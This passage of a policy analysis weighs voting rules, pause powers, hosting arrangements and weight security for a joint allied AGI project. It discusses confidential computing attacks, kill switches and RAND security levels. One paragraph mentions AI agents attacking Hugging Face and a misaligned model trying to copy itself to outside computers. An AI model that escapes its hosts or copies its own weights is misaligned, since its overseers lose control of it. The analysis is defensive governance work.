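America's allies have accepted small voting shares before. Britain joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, founded in 2016, with about 3% of the votes, and the Netherlands with about 1%. This is modest evidence that they might accept similar shares in an AI organisation, though being outvoted on whether to release a dangerous model is much more serious than being outvoted on a loan.

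Members' votes can also stop matching their contributions over time. The World Bank's large shareholders, especially the United States, now have more influence than their current contributions justify. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), members need 85% of the votes to change voting shares, so those who benefit from the old distribution can block a new one. Intelsat partly avoided this after 1973 by basing votes on how much each member used the satellites. An AI organisation could recalculate votes after each round of investment, although a member that had paid for the early, riskier training runs would reasonably object to losing influence later.

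The EU's Council offers a compromise, usually requiring the support of 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. MacAskill's double requirement for equity and founders works similarly. It seems the best of the rules for releasing weights, because neither one rich member nor a group of small ones could release them alone. For decisions where mistakes are easier to correct, such as how to spend the budget or which customers to serve, members' votes could still depend on how much money they put in.

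### Does Washington need a majority?

MacAskill gives the United States 52% because he thinks it wouldn't join with less. Belfield is more pessimistic and expects Washington to reject any voting system that could delay or overrule it. Past US behaviour partly supports both views, but also suggests a veto might be enough for the country to join.

The United States has about a sixth of the votes in the IMF. It accepted this share because important changes require 85% of the votes, which gives it a veto that no other single country has. NATO takes decisions unanimously, so every ally has a veto. In ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, the United States has 9.1% of the votes and the EU has 45.6%, but many important decisions must be unanimous. The United States also gave up its majority in Intelsat in 1973.

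The main counterexample is the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining. Forethought says the United States refused to join because it wanted weighted voting. American politicians also had other objections, including to sharing royalties, so a different voting rule might not have been enough to persuade the country to join.

Under MacAskill's two-thirds rule, any member with more than a third of the votes can block a major decision, so the United States could get its veto with 34%. The other 18 percentage points of its 52% share would give it control over ordinary decisions, including whether to start or pause a training run. Allies would find that control much harder to justify than a veto as protection for American interests. It is easier to justify on financial grounds, because if the American stake fell to 34%, the other investors would have to provide about $200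 billion more for MacAskill's trillion-dollar training run.

The United States would also give up more by joining an AI monopoly than it does by belonging to these organisations. Members of ITER can still pursue fusion at home, and NATO members keep their own armies. A country that promised not to train frontier models outside the joint laboratory would have no easy way to continue a project that its partners blocked. The United States would probably accept a smaller vote in a laboratory that competed with American companies than in one that replaced them, so allies may have to give up the monopoly if they want a larger say.

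### Votes for chips, electricity and researchers

Belfield thinks America's allies could contribute important resources as well as cash, and MacAskill's draft treaty lets members contribute services or products. Neither explains how such contributions would turn into votes.

Valuing contributions at market prices would give some essential ones very little weight. At the €0.07 per kilowatt-hour that Juijn and colleagues assume, supplying 1 gigawatt of electricity for a year costs about €613 million. A country that donated this electricity would power a data centre slightly larger than Colossus 2, but would earn less than 0.1% of a trillion-dollar project. An ally with spare power might do better to trade it for a specific right, such as having a data centre on its own territory.

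The Dutch government can contribute a promise to license exports of ASML's chipmaking machines to the project and refuse them to the project's competitors. It can't count the machines themselves as a contribution, because it doesn't own them and ASML's customers already pay for them. The promise could be worth far more than any cash the Netherlands might offer, but only while the project still needs the machines. The treaty could give the Netherlands extra votes that lapse if it stops approving exports.

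Researchers are even harder to count as a contribution, because a government can't promise that they will move or stay. It could pay their salaries and count that as a cash contribution, which would at least avoid disputes over how to value individual scientists.

ITER shows that contributions in kind can work. Its members supply most of their share as components, and they agreed in advance how much credit each component would earn, so a member whose inefficiency raises its costs gets no extra credit. But ITER is years behind schedule, partly because some large components arrived late or had defects. An AI project could also fix credits in advance but buy its chips centrally, so that one member's failure wouldn't delay everyone.

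### Are shared decisions too slow?

A joint project could lose time while governments negotiate its treaty and again whenever members have to vote. Bostrom's proposed company would mainly avoid the first delay. Intelsat's founders also reached their interim agreements quickly, but they were dealing with a less dangerous technology and had an American company ready to do the work.

Once the project is running, delays will depend on how many decisions its members insist on making jointly. Intelsat left daily management to Comsat, and an AI project could similarly let engineers choose algorithms and repair data centres without asking nine governments. Belfield's fear of gridlock is therefore a better reason to share only a few decisions than to share none.

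The evidence on those few decisions is mixed. The UN Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from its five permanent members, and it often fails to act. In a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations, delegates tended to rate organisations with consensus rules lower at solving problems and those with an independent secretariat higher, but the survey did not measure actual results. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also requires unanimity, yet Forethought finds that it can move quickly on policy because its members largely agree. Nine allied democracies might manage equally well on safety standards but struggle when one of them stood to earn a great deal from an early release.

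Under Intelsat's rules, some decisions needed less support after a 60-day deadline. This suits decisions where delay mainly costs money, but it would be a bad rule for releasing model weights, because a majority too small to approve a release at first could wait until the deadline passed.

The effect of a voting rule also depends on what happens when members can't agree. Requiring broad consent is cautious when the decision is whether to publish a model, because the weights stay private in the meantime, but reckless when the decision is whether to stop a dangerous training run, because the run continues while members argue. Under MacAskill's draft, the United States can order a pause quickly, but all eight allies together can't.

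An AI treaty could borrow from the World Trade Organization, where a panel's final decision in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. The treaty could let an independent safety inspector, or perhaps any three founders, order a 30-day pause that only a large majority could cancel. Brundage worries that a country with a secret rival programme might abuse this power to slow the project down. To guard against that, the treaty could limit how often each founder may order a pause and require new evidence for an extension. Even occasional unnecessary pauses would still set the project back, which would matter most if a competitor outside the project were only a few months behind.

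## Who can copy, run or shut off the model

A pause order from the project's safety inspector takes effect only if someone stops the machines. The people who run a data centre answer to their employer and to the government of the country where they work. If the US government told staff at an American data centre to ignore the order, the other members could complain, sue or restrict trade, but the training run would continue in the meantime.

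The host country can also change its own law. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the US government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. This power could prevent a disaster, but if it covered a joint project in the United States, the US government could stop the project without asking its partners, who would have no similar power.

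Legal rights are still useful in ordinary disputes, because a host that expects to need more chips and money from its partners has a reason to keep its promises. These rights are weakest in the situation that worries Forethought most, in which the host has just acquired AGI and may never need its partners again.

### Where the machines would be

Belfield would keep every cluster in the United States, under American guard. An ally with only remote access could not copy the model or run it independently, and could stop only its own use. His option of licensed national copies would let the ally run the model in its own country.

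Forethought would put half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the eight allies divided their half equally, each would host about 6% of the total, and their computing power might be too scattered to train the next model. The draft treaty would also let them put their entire half in one country. That would be a better fallback if the United States seized the half it hosts, but seven allies would then depend on the eighth.

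The middle-power partnership proposed by Abecassis and colleagues would have fewer core facilities than members, so most members would again rely on a foreign host, though a less dominant one. They want it to avoid machines that are foreign-owned or located in non-member countries. They say a foreign provider could steal data, insert vulnerabilities, manipulate the model's behaviour or cut off the service. A partner that hosted the cluster would technically be able to do the same. In the Airbus-style plan, national entities would run their own copies and depend on a foreign host only for new versions.

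### Weights in storage and weights in use

Forethought's split key, which six of the nine founders must combine, protects an encrypted file that nobody is using. Running the model removes most of that protection:

1. Six founders release their shares, and a computer combines them into the key.
2. The key decrypts the weights, which the data centre loads into the memory of many chips.
3. The chips use the weights to answer each request, so the weights stay in memory for as long as the service runs.

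After the second step, anyone who can read the memory can copy the weights without another key. Training is even harder to protect, because the weights change constantly and operators regularly save copies in case of a crash. The founders can't secure the finished model in advance, because it doesn't exist until the training site produces it. They have to trust that site to encrypt every saved copy and keep none for itself.

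A split key would still be useful if the members trained a dangerous model and agreed to leave it switched off. But a model worth seizing would probably be in constant use, so it would have to stay decrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for frontier models.

### Can hardware keep the host out?

Chipmakers offer a partial solution called confidential computing. The chip contains a secret key that its owner can't read. The chip checks which software it is running and sends a remote user a signed message, called an attestation, as proof. The user releases the key to the data only after receiving this proof. The chip then decrypts the data internally and encrypts it again before sending anything out. In a joint project, each founder could demand this proof before releasing its share. The technique is still developing, and NIST (2026), the US standards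 agency, listed a talk on "multi-party attestation" in the agenda for a July workshop on data-centre security.

Current chips are not as secure as a joint project would need. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with engineers from AI companies and government, points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. Current designs also can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to smuggle data out. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't rely on the separate processor, but new hardware features take years to reach the market.

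The most serious gap is that commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks. A bank renting a cloud server can probably accept this, but an ally that fears its host can't, because the host's engineers can open the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack, TEE.fail, that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, so a host could fake the proof that its partners rely on. The US government could also try to compel an American chip company to sign altered software that its chips would accept.

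Seals, sensors and shielded cabinets could at least reveal that someone had opened a machine. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips, but it still has to be developed, and they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Chips also leak information through radio signals and power use. Data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against this outside classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. These measures help more against secret copying than against open seizure, because detection won't deter a host that has decided to take the project.

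#### Joint staff

Joint staffing needs no new technology. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people in the most sensitive areas and two authorisations for critical operations. A joint project could also require the two people to come from different countries. Britain and the United States did something similar with the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963, which needed a key from an officer of each country. Foreign staff could notice unusual copying and warn their governments within hours, but they couldn't hold the building against soldiers.

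#### Kill switches

A remote kill switch could send a stop signal, which the host could block by cutting the cable. Alternatively, the chips could stop unless they regularly received fresh permission. Cutting the cable wouldn't defeat this design, but a network failure or a hack of one government's systems could halt the whole project. Chips could also require every party's approval to start training, though Belfield expects that it would take time to develop them without making them slower or less secure.

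Kill switches also conflict with other security measures. Thiergart and colleagues propose disconnecting the most sensitive network from the outside world, so a switch in London or Tokyo would need an opening that attackers could look for. Resident foreign staff could carry in signed permissions instead, but the host could arrest them.

No kill switch can erase a copy the host has already made. A determined host could copy the weights secretly, move them to chips without the switch and let its partners disable the rest. The United States could find replacement chips in its companies' data centres, so the switches would slow it down and cost it money but might not stop it from using the model.

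### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND describe five levels of protection, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
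|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers working alone or in small groups |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most operations by the leading states' agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

An attack at the top level might involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Juijn and colleagues expected attackers of their European laboratory to have at most a hundredth of that budget.

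Public evidence about companies' security consists mostly of informal estimates. Belfield thought in September 2024 that no company had reached SL3. Thiergart guessed in *Security* (May 2025) that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Anthropic had developed Mythos, rates frontier companies at roughly SL3. Together, these estimates suggest that companies improved by about one level in two years, but they come from different people who used no common test.

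The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Google DeepMind's safety framework names RAND security levels (SLs) for dangerous models but doesn't specify the measures that would meet them. Outsiders also lack agreed standards for checking companies' security. The agenda for NIST's workshop included talks on an SL3 standard and additional SL5 rules.

SL5 is still some way off. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach it within six months of deciding to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that AI may automate AI research before then. In August 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, buildings and staff procedures. If the estimates are right, none of the companies Forethought suggests hiring could yet meet the requirement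 in Forethought's draft treaty that states be unable to steal the models.

Upgrading to SL5 could also cut off allies who have only remote access, even if the host did not want to exclude them. The disconnected network in the 2026 draft is for training and internal use, and Thiergart has asked whether a laboratory at this level could serve any outside users.

These levels measure protection against outsiders and disloyal staff, not against the host government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites RAND's finding that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government help. In an American data centre, that help would come from the US government, so the measures that best protected the weights from China would also give Washington more control over them.

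### Do more members mean more theft?

A project could have nine member governments and keep the model's weights in one data centre, so adding members does not necessarily add copies. The risk of theft rises mainly when members get their own copies. If, for illustration, each site had a 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, ten sites would have about an 18% chance of at least one theft that year. Security would also differ between sites, so a thief could target the weakest.

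Secret techniques and know-how for improving AI systems are harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that weights can be kept in one guarded place, while these insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories. It lists 44 ways to steal them, and some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A split key does not protect them. Each extra government delegation or visiting team would therefore add some risk, even if it never had access to the weights.

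But a purely American project would also carry that risk. Thiergart mentions an engineer at Google who took more than 500 documents about chip design. She also says that American laboratories employ too many foreign technical staff to replace them all with citizens, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. An allied project might add fairly little risk if it employed mostly the same people under stricter rules and replaced several less secure company sites. It would add much more if each member insisted on having its own researchers, its own copy of the model and full technical reports.

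AI systems can also break through security themselves, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself to outside computers as another kind of disloyal insider, but their draft doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for it. Limiting the number of countries in a project wouldn't help much against attacks by AI systems.

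### Training across distant sites

If members could train one model across several countries, no single host would control the whole training run. Belfield doubts this is practical, but the slowdown he cites comes from a 2022 experiment with a model of only 1.3 billion weights.

Newer methods let each site train separately for many steps before the sites merge their changes. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers matched the performance of ordinary training on small models while sending about 500 times less data between sites. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents, with the chips computing about 83% of the time. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/300 of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Google has also trained Gemini models across several of its own data centres over very fast private connections.

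Distance is therefore less of an obstacle than Belfield's figure suggests, but nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model can be trained across countries over ordinary network links. Project Tapestry also gives reason for caution, because quality fell when its sites merged less often. Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated computing to keep only a marginal performance advantage, which seems optimistic for the largest training runs.

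Security may be the harder problem. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each group of machines with access to the weights in a single building and limiting how fast data can leave it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a thief would need about six months to copy it out over a connection of 1 megabit a second. But unless engineers compress them, the updates that sites exchange during training are roughly as large as the model, so a connection that slow would make training across sites impractical.

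The 2026 draft proposes sending larger transfers on encrypted disks, but acknowledges that training across sites "may prove infeasible". As a speculative alternative, it suggests that sites could exchange disks once a day for some kinds of training. Thiergart and colleagues are still asking whether several layers of encryption could make long-distance connections safe enough.

Spreading the work also doesn't keep the weights from any host, because in the merging methods each site normally holds a complete working copy of the model, which would be worth stealing. The arrangement would protect members against one country stopping the run, but more governments could take the finished model.

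### Depending on American chips

A project without the United States would avoid an American host but would still train on American-designed chips. An embargo wouldn't switch off chips the project already had unless they needed regular permission to run. The hardware controls that some proposals include for AI safety could therefore work against middle powers. If Washington or an American company held the permission keys, it could disable a data centre in France as effectively as one in the United States. A middle-power project would need to hold those keys itself and be able to test the chips' built-in software.

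Chinese chips are not much of an alternative, even for governments willing to depend on Beijing. According to leaked comments reported by Transformer, DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. Huawei expected to make about 750,000 chips in 2026 for all of China's AI companies, and Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years. A foreign government would presumably have to wait behind Chinese companies.

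### Seizure, withdrawal and shutdown

The table shows what would probably happen in three kinds of crisis. The first row would roughly apply to Amodei's entente and Bostrom's company if their machines stayed in the United States. Brundage doesn't say where his project's machines would be.

| Arrangement | The host seizes the project | A member withdraws | Members disagree about a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
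| All clusters in the US (Belfield, Aschenbrenner) | Allies lose access | An ally loses access and probably its investment | Washington decides |
| Half in the US, with a split key and kill switches (Forethought) | The US may copy weights in use; allies keep their data centres | The leaver keeps machines on its soil, but its key share opens nothing alone | Any founder may be able to stop the machines |
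| One site in a neutral country (MAGIC) | The host gets the only laboratory | The leaver loses access but can restart its own programme | No rule for resolving the dispute |
| A few shared sites (Abecassis, Petropoulos, Leicht) | Others continue only if another site has the weights | A departing host may keep a cluster | Each host can stop its own site |
| National copies (Airbus for AI, Belfield's other option) | Others keep the current version but may lose updates | The leaver keeps its copy | Nobody can stop every copy |

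Of the first three arrangements, Forethought's gives allies the most protection against an American seizure, provided that they hold a complete encrypted copy of the weights. Any six of the eight other founders could then unlock it and run the model on their own machines. Without that copy, they would hold keys to a file they might not be able to reach, so the treaty should require one outside the United States. The treaty should also deal with several founders leaving at once. If four of the nine left and took their key shares, the remaining five couldn't unlock the weights. The members would have to agree on a new key before the departures took effect.

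Forethought's plan has more trouble with a disagreement about shutting down, because the key controls only when the model starts. If every founder can use every kill switch, one nervous or hacked government could interrupt services for everyone. If each founder can disable only its own chips, the United States can keep running the model on its half. The founders could instead make the key expire every week. The model would then stop unless six founders renewed the key, so any four could shut it down by refusing. This rule favours caution, but it would work only if the chips deleted the weights when the key expired, which a host with physical access might prevent.

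If the project had only one laboratory, a small neutral host would be less able than the United States to defy the other members. But it also couldn't defend the laboratory against a powerful member, and the project would have no backup copy elsewhere.

An emergency pause procedure inside the laboratory could help with any of the centralised designs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends letting technical staff as well as leaders trigger a pause, so the people who first notice a danger needn't wait for a vote. But the board it proposes would get its binding authority from Congress. Allies would need their own members on such a board, and their own engineers in the control room, to know whether a pause had happened.

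National copies offer the best protection against seizure, but they also make a dangerous model hardest to withdraw. If members discovered that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, an operator with one central service could withdraw it the same day. A consortium with ten national copies would need ten governments to delete theirs, and a government that had left the consortium might refuse. Members should therefore distribute copies only of models they could accept never getting back.
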